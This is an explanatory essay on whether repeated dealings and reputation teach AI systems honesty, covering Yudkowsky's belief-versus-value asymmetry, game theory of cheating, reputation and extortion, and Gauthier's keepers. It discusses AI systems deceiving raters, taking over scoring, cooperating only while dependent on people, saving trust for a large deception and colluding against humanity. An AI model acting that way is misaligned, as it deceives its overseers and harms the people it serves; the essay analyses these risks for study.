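# Whether reality rewards honesty and cooperation, and whether such rewards last once an agent no longer needs others

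## The claim that reality corrects beliefs but not values, and the reply from cooperation

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to pursue. Developers build a modern AI system by giving a large neural network examples or tasks, scoring what it produces, and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve the score. This procedure, called gradient descent, reliably yields competent systems, but researchers disagree about whether it also yields systems with good values. One of the best-known arguments for pessimism is that training fixes a system's false beliefs because they make its predictions fail, but it need not correct bad values in a comparable way.

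One reply is that reality includes other agents. People stop buying from a seller who lies and stop working with a partner who cheats, so an agent that depends on others might learn honesty much as it learns physics, from the consequences of its mistakes. This reply is harder to apply to a *superintelligence*, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly everything, because such a system might not need people to trade or work with it.

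### Yudkowsky's asymmetry

The argument's standard form comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It is item 21 of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022), a catalogue of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with at least the breadth of human ability, would kill everyone. In the version that MIRI hosts, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

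1. Questions about what the world is like, and about which actions have which effects, have a single answer or a small cluster of answers.
2. A learner with a wrong answer makes wrong predictions. In Yudkowsky's phrase, "reality hits back". Training penalises the error and shifts the learner towards the right answer. It also repairs a bad method of forming beliefs, since a bad method produces bad predictions too.
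3. Goals have no single right answer of this kind. Very many different goals are stable, in the sense that an agent could reflect on its goal at length and still keep it.
4. Training compares conduct only on the cases that come up. A goal that produces the right conduct on those cases and the wrong conduct elsewhere draws no penalty.
5. So when a system moves into situations unlike its training, its abilities tend to carry over further than its good behaviour does.

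Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favored our ancestors only for how well they passed on their genes. Humans became intelligent enough to land on the Moon, but their desires diverged so far from spreading genes that they invented contraception. Yudkowsky adds, in item 22, that a fairly simple structure explains why complicated thinking machinery works at all, and that no similarly simple core exists for being aligned. Defenders of the argument also point out that repeated failures push a system with half of an engineer's skills towards the other half, but no such pressure acts on a system that cares about half of what people care about.

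The evolutionary evidence is a single, disputed case. Some alignment researchers think AI training is more like learning within one human lifetime, in which rewards in the brain gradually shape what a person cares about, than like the evolution of a species. But the central step, that agents who behave the same way may have different goals, doesn't need the analogy, because a toy example is enough to show it.

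Imagine two AI agents that sell used bicycles online. One wants its buyers to know the truth about the bicycles, and the other wants profit. Suppose that hiding a cracked frame brings in an extra $40, but a buyer who discovers the crack leaves a review that costs the seller $300 in later sales. If half of all buyers discover the crack, hiding it costs an average of $150 in later sales, more than the $40 gained. The profit seeker therefore discloses every crack, as the honest seller does, and the two have identical listings and ratings.

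Suppose the honest seller wrongly thinks a certain make of brake is safe, and the profit seeker wrongly thinks buyers never look at frames. Returned bicycles and angry reviews soon correct both beliefs. But nothing that happens in this marketplace counts against wanting profit, and the profit seeker studied its reviews so carefully because it wanted profit. The two agents behave differently only when conditions change. If the profit seeker becomes so good at repainting frames that only one buyer in ten notices a crack, hiding one costs $30 on average and still gains $40. The profit seeker then starts hiding cracks, while the honest seller carries on as before.

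The same thing can happen inside neural networks. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that two networks can perform equally well on their training data while computing their outputs in essentially different ways, and can then behave differently on new data. It concludes that standard testing cannot give enough assurance about widely deployed, generally intelligent systems. Alignment researchers call one version of this problem *inner alignment*. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes it as getting models to behave well for the right reasons, so that their good behaviour extends from situations people can check to those they can't.

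### What the two sellers value

For the profit-seeking bicycle seller, honesty has *instrumental value*, which means that the seller values it only because it helps to get something else. For the honest seller, buyers' knowing the truth has *terminal value*, which means that the seller values it for its own sake. *The superintelligent will* (Bostrom, 2012) makes the same distinction between final and intermediary goals, and defends the "orthogonality thesis", on which more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. That thesis is about which minds are possible, so someone who thinks social life teaches honesty can accept it and still hold that most minds that grow up among others will become honest.

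Behaviour is what an agent does, while a *prosocial disposition* is a standing tendency to act honestly, cooperatively or fairly towards others. The two sellers behave alike as long as reviews affect their sales, but only the honest seller has the disposition. This difference is hard to see from the outside, which is why much of the evidence on cooperation leaves unclear whether the cooperators have the disposition.

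*Intended values* are the values that an AI system's makers, or people at large, want it to have. Standards for meeting them vary a great deal, and Yudkowsky's in the 2022 essay is very low. He would count alignment as solved if anyone at all survived, and he sets aside all finer questions about whose morality a machine should follow. By that standard, even limited decency learned from trading with people would be worth a lot if it lasted.

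### The reply from cooperation

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, gives one of the fullest statements of the reply in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), an essay he wrote to reject it. According to the reply, superintelligences develop through training, which may place a young mind among other agents with their own desires, where it is rewarded for playing fair and penalized for crossing others. There may not be many ways to grow up successfully in such a world, and one common way may be to adopt kindness and respect for what others want as core goals, much as humans did. The resulting AI might have no taste for human art or jokes but could still be a good neighbour.

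The evidence for this comes from people. No simple change to human psychology seems to make those who have it far more successful at reproducing. Sociopathy, for example, has not reached "fixation", the point at which every member of a population has a trait. If caring about others had no benefit, one might expect people without it to have taken over long ago. The proposed explanation is that humans are good at detecting cheats, as well as people who want a deal but don't care about the other party, so such people do worse. On this view, real concern for others is useful when others can readily check it. Soares assembles the view from remarks by several people, including advocates of shard theory, which treats an agent's values as a collection of drives that rewards have built up in particular situations. He thinks the view is wrong, chiefly because a mind can get the benefits of niceness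 by other means.

The sociopathy point shows that caring about others has not been a losing trait among humans. But it shows less than its supporters want, because sociopathy has not died out either. We would expect a lasting mixture of people who care about others and people who cheat if cheating is advantageous while cheats are rare.

The reply also gets support from two of its opponents. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares ask why people sometimes keep a promise after the other side can do nothing more for them. They give the standard answer. A reputation for keeping promises is valuable among people who will deal with one another repeatedly, but its benefits lie far in the future, and genes for keeping promises only when reputation is at stake are hard for natural selection to find.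 A general distaste for lying and cheating was easier to evolve. *Human Values Are Contingent*, from the same supplement, likewise traces friendship to the need for allies in a tribe. So on their account, social rewards at least once turned something instrumentally useful into something people value for its own sake. They doubt that gradient descent would find the same shortcut. Both sides therefore accept that the conversion happened in humans, but they disagree about how often it happens and in what kinds of mind.

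Others expect the conversion to happen more widely. According to Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, economic cooperation will multiply specialised instrumental goals, and there is no reason why these should not become "felt goals". This shifts the burden of proof to those who doubt the conversion, but it doesn't explain how the conversion would happen. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) does propose a mechanism, in which an advanced AI might have an instrumental reason to rewrite its own goals because different goals would make it better at cooperating and bargaining. For instance, the profit-seeking bicycle seller might win contracts it cannot get now if it could permanently become an agent that hates deceiving customers, and if others could see that it had changed.

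### The temptation to cheat

Cooperation is not always the best move for each party. The standard model of this problem is the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each of two players gains by cheating whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. In the version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, two prisoners in separate cells each face two years. Either can inform on the other, which takes one year off the informer's sentence and adds two to the other's.

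| | Second prisoner stays silent | Second prisoner informs |
|---|---|---|
| **First prisoner stays silent** | 2 years each | First 4 years, second 1 year |
| **First prisoner informs** | First 1 year, second 4 years | 3 years each |

If the second prisoner stays silent, the first serves one year by informing and two by staying silent. If the second informs, the first serves three years by informing and four by staying silent. Informing shortens the first prisoner's sentence by a year in both cases, and the same is true for the second. If each chooses the better option, both therefore serve three years, when they would have served two if both had stayed silent. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that this result doesn't depend on selfishness. The years stand for whatever the players care about, and two devoted altruists with different causes can face the same problem.

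All this assumes a *one-shot game*, which the players play once with no later consequences. In a *repeated game* the same players meet again, and a player who cheats may suffer for it later. Markets add *reputation*, which is what others believe about an agent based on its record and use to decide whether to deal with it. The reply from cooperation depends on the claim that real social life is much more like the repeated game, at least when the players meet often enough and cheats run a real risk of being caught.

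Suppose reality does reward cooperation. Yudkowsky's claim that reality never punishes bad values is then false if taken literally, because other agents are part of reality and they punish some of those values. An agent whose goals make it rob everyone it meets will not prosper in a town with a police force. The careful version of the argument survives, because other agents punish conduct, and the two bicycle sellers behave identically. To defeat this version, a defender of the reply has to show either that social pressure affects the goals behind conduct, perhaps because lasting pretence is difficult or takes a lot of resources, or that good conduct is enough on its own because the pressure that sustains it will never ease.

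### Feedback that people design

A different but similar-sounding reply is that training signals can correct values too. If developers penalise a model each time they catch it lying, a lie counts against it as much as a false prediction does. Developers can refine the penalties as training goes on, first penalising any lie and later penalising misjudgments about the rare cases where a lie would be right. On this view, the asymmetry between beliefs and values arises only from what developers choose to score.

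Yudkowsky answers, in items 18 and 20 of the essay that MIRI hosts, that such signals do not reliably measure alignment. Human raters make systematic errors, and a system can also earn a high score by deceiving the raters or taking control of the scoring. Whether people can build good enough feedback is a large question, but the reply from cooperation concerns feedback that nobody has to build. Customers, rivals and partners push back to defend their own interests. The idea is attractive because this pressure could continue after training ends and does not require anyone to write down what good values are. But nobody aimed the pressure at the intended values, so if it favours them, that is partly luck.

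The two kinds of feedback differ in who decides which conduct to punish, a designer with an idea of good values or a counterparty with something to lose. In practice they mix. A company may train a model on customers' ratings, or a laboratory may place many agents in a simulated economy and select the ones that do well. Soares's summary of the cooperation view covers both training among other agents and training that people design to produce friendliness.

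Some people now reject the asymmetry for a reason unrelated to feedback from other agents. In *Dialogue* (2026), an exchange about whether goodness is a "natural abstraction", a concept that many different learners would converge on, one participant proposes that the best language models came to grasp what it is to be good somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. If they have, alignment would seem to have a learnable core, contrary to item 22. Yet an accurate idea of what people consider good is a belief, and Yudkowsky's argument already predicts that training will improve beliefs. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares remark that one need not get drunk to predict what drunk people will say, or be friendly to predict friendly creatures. A model's grasp of goodness counts against the asymmetry only if it also governs what the model does.

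### Four questions

The strength of the reply from cooperation depends on the answers to four questions, which apply equally to a theorem, an experiment with students, the history of a market or a test of AI agents.

1. **Does prosocial conduct pay?** An agent that deals honestly has to end up with more of what it wants than one that lies whenever lying looks profitable. Otherwise the social world is teaching the wrong lesson.
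2. **Do others reward the disposition, or only its visible part?** In the bicycle market they reward accurate listings, and the profit seeker collects the full reward. A market in which buyers could somehow tell the two sellers apart would be much better news.
3. **Does the rewarded conduct match intended values?** Members of a price-fixing ring keep their word to one another, at their customers' expense. Yudkowsky expects something like this on a larger scale in item 34 of his list, where twenty superintelligences cooperate among themselves and leave humanity out.
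4. **Does it outlast dependence?** *Dependence* is how much an agent would lose if others stopped dealing with it or turned against it. A village shopkeeper has a lot of it, and the owner of the only well has very little. Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), divides visions of the future into "AI monotheism", where one system improves itself until it far outstrips everything else, and "AI polytheism", where many AIs compete. In a polytheistic future an AI may go on needing other AIs long after it has stopped needing people. Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently capable system to free itself from human infrastructure without much difficulty, and if he is right, honesty of the profit seeker's kind would end there.

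## When repeated dealings and reputation make honesty pay

Whether honesty is more profitable than cheating depends on a few quantities, such as how likely the parties are to meet again and how often cheating is discovered. Game theorists usually work with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the players earn points.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 3 each | First 0, second 5 |
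| **First player cheats** | First 5, second 0 | 1 each |

In a single round, cheating earns more whatever the other player does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0).

### What one cheat costs

Suppose the players keep meeting, with no fixed last round. The *discount factor*, written δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round relative to this one. It reflects both impatience and the chance that there is no next round. At δ = 0.9, a point in the next round is worth 0.9 points now, a point in the round after that is worth 0.81, and a point in every round after this one is worth δ/(1 − δ) = 9 points in total.

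Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, illustrate the effect of repetition with a strategy called grim trigger. A grim-trigger player cooperates until somebody cheats and then cheats for ever. Cheating such a partner brings 5 points instead of 3, a gain of 2. From the next round on, both players earn 1 point instead of 3, a loss of 2 every round. Cooperating therefore pays when

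2 ≤ 2 × δ/(1 − δ),

which holds when δ is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, give an example with the same threshold. When δ is below one half, the only *equilibrium*, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone, is for both players to cheat in every round. At one half, permanent cooperation becomes an equilibrium too.

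So far the partner always notices. Let m be the *detection probability*, the chance that a lie or a broken agreement comes to light and people trace it to its author. The cheat still gains 2 for certain but now loses the later points only with probability m, so honesty pays when

2 ≤ m × δ/(1 − δ) × 2.

| Discount factor δ | Smallest share of cheats that partners must catch |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
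| 0.6 | 67% |
| 0.75 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 11% |
| 0.99 | 1% |

A player who plans to cheat in every round until somebody notices faces the same threshold, because each cheat is the same gamble. If, in a fraction f of rounds, partners wrongly conclude that an honest player has cheated, the threshold detection rate rises by 2f. At δ = 0.9, a 5% rate of false alarms nearly doubles it, from 11% to 21%. The threshold rises partly because honesty no longer guarantees the partner's good opinion, and partly because a relationship that may end by accident is worth less.

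With other payoffs the condition keeps the same shape:

**gain from cheating ≤ detection probability × weight of the future × value of continued dealings per round**

The bicycle sellers fit this form. The $300 that a bad review costs a seller is already the total loss over later sales, so it combines the last two terms. Better repainting lowers only the probability of detection.

Reputation makes the last term larger, because a cheat may lose other partners as well as the victim. If a player has ten partners, each worth 2 points a round, and all of them would leave on hearing of one cheat, the required detection rate at δ = 0.5 falls from 100% to 10%. This works only if other people hear about the cheating and act on it. Conitzer and a co-author modelled players on a social network who learn of cheating from their neighbours. Conitzer and Oesterheld report that small changes in the conditions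 could switch the group that can sustain cooperation from every player to none. This is probably because players who are going to cheat anyway can't threaten to withdraw their cooperation, so each player who stops cooperating weakens everyone else's reason to cooperate.

A more capable agent may plan further ahead, which favours honesty. It may also be harder to catch and need its partners less, and both of those favour cheating. An agent with δ = 0.9 whose partners notice a fifth of its cheats expects to lose 0.2 × 9 × 2 = 3.6 points by cheating, more than the 2 it would gain, so it stays honest. If δ rises to 0.99, the expected loss grows to almost 40 points. But if the agent also learns to hide all but one cheat in a hundred, the loss drops to 1.98, slightly less than the gain, so it cheats. Because the terms are multiplied, no amount of patience helps once continued dealings are worth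 nothing to the agent. The gain from cheating may grow as well, because a capable agent can do more with what it takes. Patience alone also doesn't ensure a high δ, since an AI system that expects its developers to replace it next month has few future dealings to lose, however carefully it plans.

### Axelrod's tournaments and their corrections

The inequality describes the best reply only to a partner who punishes cheating. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments to study how cooperators do among players with many different strategies. Academics and computer hobbyists sent in programs to play the repeated game with the payoffs above, 14 for the first tournament and 63 for the second. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. The winner both times was Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round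 and then copies its opponent's previous move. Axelrod thought it won because it was simple, never cheated first, retaliated, returned to cooperation when its opponent did, and wasn't designed to outscore its opponent.

Tit for Tat can never outscore the program it is playing, as *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* points out. It won because the organisers ranked programs by average score over all matches, and it did reasonably well in nearly all of them.

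Tit for Tat's win depended partly on luck and partly on the other entries. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reran the tournament 25,000 times using its surviving Fortran code. Tit for Tat won 63% of the runs. A more elaborate entry by Otto Borufsen, which tries to break out of cycles of retaliation and gives up on hostile opponents, won 31%. The other entries suited Tit for Tat unusually well, since programs cooperated on 75% of moves and many entrants, knowing the result of the first tournament, had designed their programs to resemble Tit for Tat or cooperate with it.

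Accidents hurt Tit for Tat, since one accidental cheat can set two players using it retaliating against each other in turn. When Knight and colleagues gave every move a 1% chance of flipping, average cooperation fell to 65% and Tit for Tat dropped below Borufsen's entry, which came only tenth. The winner under noise cooperated on 61% of moves, somewhat less than the average. In a larger contest of 272 strategies without noise, strategies trained by machine learning took most of the top places. These cooperated strongly with one another and appeared to exploit weaker opponents. In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Tit for Tat never won in 50,000 repetitions of a tournament among 176 strategies.

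Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, ran 45,686 tournaments with fields drawn at random from 195 strategies. In some of these, a match could end after any round with a fixed probability. Strategies that mostly cheat took over the top ranks once that probability reached about 10%, which corresponds to δ = 0.9, well above the threshold at which cooperation pays against a grim-trigger partner. They did well because a random field contains many programs that forgive too much or never punish, and others that cheat regardless, and cheating is the better choice against all of these. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, conclude that no single strategy yet does well in every kind of environment.

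The tournaments therefore support the claim that cooperation pays, but with a condition. Reciprocity does well when the other players mostly reciprocate, as many did in Axelrod's second tournament.

### Extortion

For three decades it seemed that a player could not impose an unfair split in this game by a simple fixed rule. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that such rules exist. Their extortionate player looks only at the previous round and cooperates with a set probability:

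| What happened in the last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Extortioner cooperated, opponent cheated | 1/2 |
| Extortioner cheated, opponent cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both cheated | 0 |

If both players always cheat, each earns 1 point a round. With these odds, the extortioner's long-run average exceeds 1 point by three times as much as the opponent's, whatever the opponent does. The opponent can raise its own score only by raising the extortioner's three times as much. It does best by cooperating in every round, which earns it about 1.91 points a round while the extortioner earns 3.73. If both always cooperated, each would earn 3. Tit for Tat belongs to the same mathematical family, with a factor of 1 instead of 3.

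An opponent that keeps adjusting its play to improve its score tends to end up cooperating fully, and so accepting the bad deal. Press and Dyson found this in all of their many numerical trials, though they did not prove that it always happens. An opponent who realises that the extortioner might change course can also refuse to cooperate, which lowers both scores, and hope for better terms. That fails if the extortioner has fixed its strategy and stopped watching. So in this game one party learns to cooperate by trial and error, while the other, which is neither fair nor reliably cooperative, takes most of the benefit.

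Extortioners do badly against each other, though. Two players who both use the rule in the table will sooner or later cheat in the same round, and from then on neither cooperates again and each gets only 1 point per round. The more common extortioners become, the more often they meet, which limits how far they can spread through a population. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) argues that they are unstable under evolution. When Knight and colleagues added strategies of this family to Axelrod's second field, a generous member of the family won overall. But a lone extortioner among players who merely adapt rarely meets another extortioner. In one laboratory study, *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, a computer that extorted people earned more than a generous one when the games were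 long and people knew they faced a machine.

### When everyone knows the last round

Suppose the game lasts exactly 100 rounds and both players know it. In round 100, both cheat because there is no later round in which they could be punished. Nothing that happens in round 99 can then change round 100, so both cheat in round 99 too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so two perfectly rational players never cooperate. Game theorists call this reasoning *backward induction*. Its prediction conflicts with many experiments in which people cooperated for much of the game.

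Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that a small doubt about whether a player is self-interested is enough to restore cooperation. Suppose the first player is purely self-interested, but the second believes there is a 10% chance that it is bound to play Tit for Tat. If the first player cheats an opponent who has just cooperated, it reveals that it is self-interested, and by backward induction both then cheat for the rest of the game. While many rounds remain, the first player therefore does better to imitate Tit for Tat. The second player cooperates too, because a Tit for Tat partner would return cooperation and even a self-interested partner has good reason to act like one.

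The paper also gives an upper limit on how much cheating there can be. The limit depends on the size of the doubt and on the payoffs, but not on the length of the game. With the payoffs used here and a 10% doubt, cheating can occur in at most the last 63 rounds, whether the game lasts 100 rounds or 10,000. This limit applies to equilibria that no other equilibrium would improve on for both players. The paper describes its bounds as loose, so the real figure may be much lower.

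This result strongly supports the reply from cooperation as far as conduct goes, but it is less encouraging about character. During the long cooperative stretch, the self-interested player does exactly what a committed Tit for Tat player would do, so the second player learns nothing from watching. After 9,000 friendly rounds, the second player should still put the chance of a committed partner at 10%. Cooperation can even survive when the second player knows the first is self-interested, provided the first isn't sure that the second knows. The first keeps pretending to be committed and the second pretends to believe it, because both benefit.

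A suspected commitment to reciprocate does more to sustain cooperation than a suspected taste for mutual cooperation. Kreps and colleagues consider a second model, in which a player might enjoy cooperating with someone who cooperates in return. If only one player might be like this, and everyone knows that the other isn't, cheating throughout is the only equilibrium. If both might be, long cooperation is possible, but so is permanent cheating.

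Uncertainty about when dealings will end can also make cooperation possible. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that even a very small departure from shared certainty about the number of rounds is enough. Cooperation fares worse when the number of rounds is fixed and strategies evolve. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, traced the success of cooperation in Axelrod's best-known evolutionary simulation to restrictions on which strategies could take part. Without those restrictions, exploiters eventually drove cooperation out, although partial cooperation could flourish for long periods first.

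### Advisers who save up trust

In most relationships, unlike in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the stakes change over time. A financial adviser may answer a hundred small questions before the client asks what to do with a pension. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone deciding whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. Consistently accurate information builds credibility, so even an adviser with bad motives has a reason to provide it. The paper also describes when such an adviser should use that credibility to deceive.

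Suppose a hostile adviser wants a client to go wrong. The adviser loses as many points as are at stake by answering honestly and gains as many by lying successfully, but the client discovers every lie afterwards and never listens again. If four questions come up, with stakes of 1, 1, 1 and 20, lying at once gains 1 point, while telling the truth three times and lying on the last question gains 20 − 3 = 17. The adviser will therefore answer all the small questions honestly, as long as the client still thinks the adviser is probably a friend. If all four stakes were 1, waiting until the last question to lie would lose 2 points, so the adviser would lie immediately.

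The same pattern is common in models of reputation. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), writing about secret intelligence sources, observe that trust-building typically comes before exploitation. Axelrod (1979) treated military surprise as a resource that a rational actor might save for a more important occasion, since using a means of deception usually risks revealing it. He concluded that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting an opponent when the stakes are large, and that better observation technology may increase the potential for surprise. A record of honesty when stakes are small is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave when they are large, particularly if the agent can tell the difference.

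According to *Dynamic Deception* (2016), a better-informed player is tempted to use up its advantage a little at a time when its partners can't be certain that anyone has deceived them. In that model, the expected time until the truth is fully revealed is infinite. One clear lie can end a relationship in Sobel's setting, but someone who hears a long run of slightly misleading statements may never reach a point at which to walk away.

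Honesty can also damage a reputation. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, considers an adviser who wants the same thing as the decision maker, who suspects that the adviser may be biased towards one option. If the facts favour that option, saying so will make her look biased and people will discount her later advice, so she has a reason to lie now. If she cares enough about her reputation, her advice carries no information, even though her motives are good. An agent earns a good reputation by looking trustworthy to a particular audience, and a prejudiced or mistaken audience will reward the wrong behaviour.

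*Persuasion for the Long-Run* (Best and Quigley, 2016) reaches a more favourable result. It compares an adviser that relies on its future credibility with one that can commit in advance to any rule for what to report. The first adviser can do as well as the second only if the best rule is an honest one. Some policies of selective deception would benefit an adviser that could commit to them, but reputation alone can't fully support them.

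### Unfair bargains and cartels

Repetition can sustain many outcomes besides cooperation. According to the *folk theorem*, so called because game theorists knew it before anyone published it, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any pattern of payoffs that the game allows and that leaves each player better off than the worst the others could force on it. The proof generalises grim trigger. Everyone follows the agreed pattern, and if a player departs from it, the others hold that player to its worst outcome. Punishing someone can also hurt the punishers, and Fudenberg and Maskin addressed this difficulty. In their construction for two players, cheating sets off a limited period in which each player holds the other down, and anyone who breaks off the punishment restarts it. With three or more players, the construction needs an extra condition so that those who carry out punishments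 can be rewarded.

In the game used here, each player can always secure 1 point a round by cheating, so if both are patient enough, they can sustain any feasible pair of averages above 1. Suppose both cooperate in odd rounds, while in even rounds the second player cooperates and the first cheats. The first averages 4 points and the second 1.5. If any departure from this routine leads to permanent cheating, neither player gains by departing at δ = 0.9. The second player accepts the routine because the alternative is 1 point a round. Permanent cheating by both is also an equilibrium. Repetition makes fair cooperation possible, but which equilibrium the players reach depends on something else, such as custom, bargaining strength or history.

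Knowing when the game will end doesn't narrow the possible outcomes much either. The result of Kreps and colleagues depends on the second player suspecting that the first might be playing Tit for Tat in particular. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that a small suspicion of some other suitable fixed behaviour can support any outcome the folk theorem allows, including very unequal ones.

The theorem's floor, the payoff a player can secure even with everyone else against it, is closely related to how much that player depends on the others. An agent that does almost as well alone as with others won't accept much less than it could get alone, while its partners may have to accept very little. Models in which one party is much stronger extend this point.

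Cooperation between two players can harm other people. Suppose the players are cement firms and the points are millions of dollars a quarter. Cooperating means keeping to an agreed high price, and cheating means undercutting it. Each firm earns $3 million if both keep to the agreement and $1 million if they compete. Their combined gain of $4 million comes from builders and house buyers, who aren't party to the agreement. The calculation is the same as before, so the cartel holds when δ is at least 0.5 and each firm sees the other's prices. Patience and good monitoring sustain price-fixing for the same reason that they keep a bicycle seller honest.

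Economists have long used the repeated prisoner's dilemma to study cartel pricing, which Press and Dyson name as one of its standard applications. Conitzer and Oesterheld want to help AI systems cooperate, but they warn in a footnote that cooperation between pricing algorithms is a problem, since people generally want firms to compete. Collusion also succeeded in a 2004 tournament marking the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's contests. Glynatsi and Knight recount that a team from Southampton University submitted 60 of the 233 entries and programmed them to recognise one another and collude to raise one member's score, and that three of them took the top three places.

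Cooperation in the game-theoretic sense is therefore not always prosocial. Repeated dealings give an agent reason to treat others well only if they can notice a wrong and withdraw something in response. Builders who overpay for cement can restrain the cartel only if they can discover the agreement and then either buy elsewhere or bring in a regulator who can impose a fine larger than the profits.

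## Whether the disposition is rewarded or only its visible part

Repeated dealings penalise only detected cheating, and moral philosophers have long worried about people who exploit this. In chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes describes a character called the Foole, who "hath sayd in his heart, there is no such thing as Justice". The Foole makes agreements when they benefit him and breaks them when breaking them benefits him more. A century later, David Hume described a subtler version, the "sensible knave", who agrees that honesty is a good general rule and follows it except when cheating is both safe and profitable.

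Hobbes replied to the Foole that people admit a covenant-breaker into their society only by mistake, and nobody can sensibly rely on other people's mistakes. This reply works against a Foole who announces that he will break covenants when it benefits him, or whose cheating is discovered. Hume's knave keeps his principle to himself and isn't caught, and Hume conceded that it would be hard to convince him by argument. Hume appealed instead to the peace of mind that honest people enjoy, which a knave without a conscience doesn't miss.

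The knave is punished only for misjudging which occasions are safe. Suppose it deals honestly with most partners but cheats ten of them when it expects to get away with it. In the game from the previous section, it gains 2 points from each cheat and loses 18 points of later cooperation, at δ = 0.9, for each one that comes to light. If one of the ten comes to light, the knave finishes 2 points ahead. If two do, it finishes 16 points behind and learns that fewer occasions are safe than it thought. Like the profit-seeking bicycle seller, it has only corrected a belief, and it can respond by choosing its occasions better.

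### Gauthier's case for being trustworthy

David Gauthier tried to show in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that the disposition itself is rewarded. He argues that before people make a deal, they try to judge whether the other person would cheat, and they turn away anyone who seems likely to. Someone disposed to cheat may therefore lose deals without ever having cheated.

Gauthier compares opportunists ("straightforward maximizers"), who do whatever benefits them most given what others are doing, with keepers ("constrained maximizers"), who keep agreements with people who seem disposed to keep theirs and otherwise act like opportunists. As Esmaeili (2021) explains in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*, opportunists do better if nobody can read anyone else's disposition, because they exploit the keepers they meet. If everyone can read everyone else's, keepers do better, because they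 cooperate with one another and nobody makes deals with opportunists. Gauthier thinks real people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but without certainty.

For the translucent case he puts the payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Payoff to a keeper whom an opportunist exploits |
| u' | Payoff when there is no cooperation |
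| u'' | Payoff when both cooperate (more than u', less than 1) |
| 1 | Payoff to an opportunist who exploits a keeper |
| r | Share of keepers in the population |
| p | Chance that two keepers who meet recognise each other and cooperate |
| q | Chance that a keeper who meets an opportunist fails to recognise it, while the opportunist recognises the keeper |

A keeper can expect u' as a baseline. With probability rp it meets another keeper and they cooperate, which adds u'' − u'. With probability (1 − r)q it meets an opportunist who exploits it, which costs it u'. An opportunist has the same baseline and, with probability rq, exploits a keeper and gains 1 − u'. Their expected payoffs are therefore:

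Keeper: u' + rp(u'' − u') − (1 − r)qu'

Opportunist: u' + rq(1 − u')

The keeper does better when rp(u'' − u') is greater than rq(1 − u') + (1 − r)qu'. Dividing both sides by rq(u'' − u') gives Gauthier's condition:

**p/q > (1 − u')/(u'' − u') + (1 − r)u'/(r(u'' − u'))**

The first term on the right compares the gain from exploiting someone with the gain from cooperating. The second reflects the keeper's losses to opportunists, which matter more when opportunists are common. If u' = 1/3, u'' = 2/3 and half the population are keepers, the terms are 2 and 1. Mutual recognition must then be more than three times as likely as exploitation. If keepers recognise each other 60% of the time, for example, opportunists must succeed in fooling them less than 20% of the time. The required ratio changes with the share of keepers:

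| Share of keepers (r) | p must exceed q by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 25% | 5 |
| 10% | 11 |

As in Axelrod's tournaments, cooperation does best where it is already common. But even where nearly everyone keeps their word, recognition must be about twice as likely as exploitation for cooperation to be worthwhile.

The formula also assumes that everyone has the same q. Suppose one agent reads others perfectly, so nobody would exploit it if it were a keeper. As an opportunist, it could fool a share s of the keepers it met. With the payoffs above, being a keeper pays only if p is more than 2s. Since p can't be more than 1, an agent that can fool over half of the keepers does better as an opportunist, however good keepers are at recognising one another. Gauthier urges people to get better at detecting insincerity, but that helps only if they can keep up with the deceiver.

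Gauthier's keepers do not honour every agreement. He recommends a disposition to cooperate only on nearly fair terms because, as Esmaeili explains, someone known to accept any deal slightly better than nothing will get only such offers. This disposition would also protect a player against the extortionate strategies of Press and Dyson.

### Objections to Gauthier

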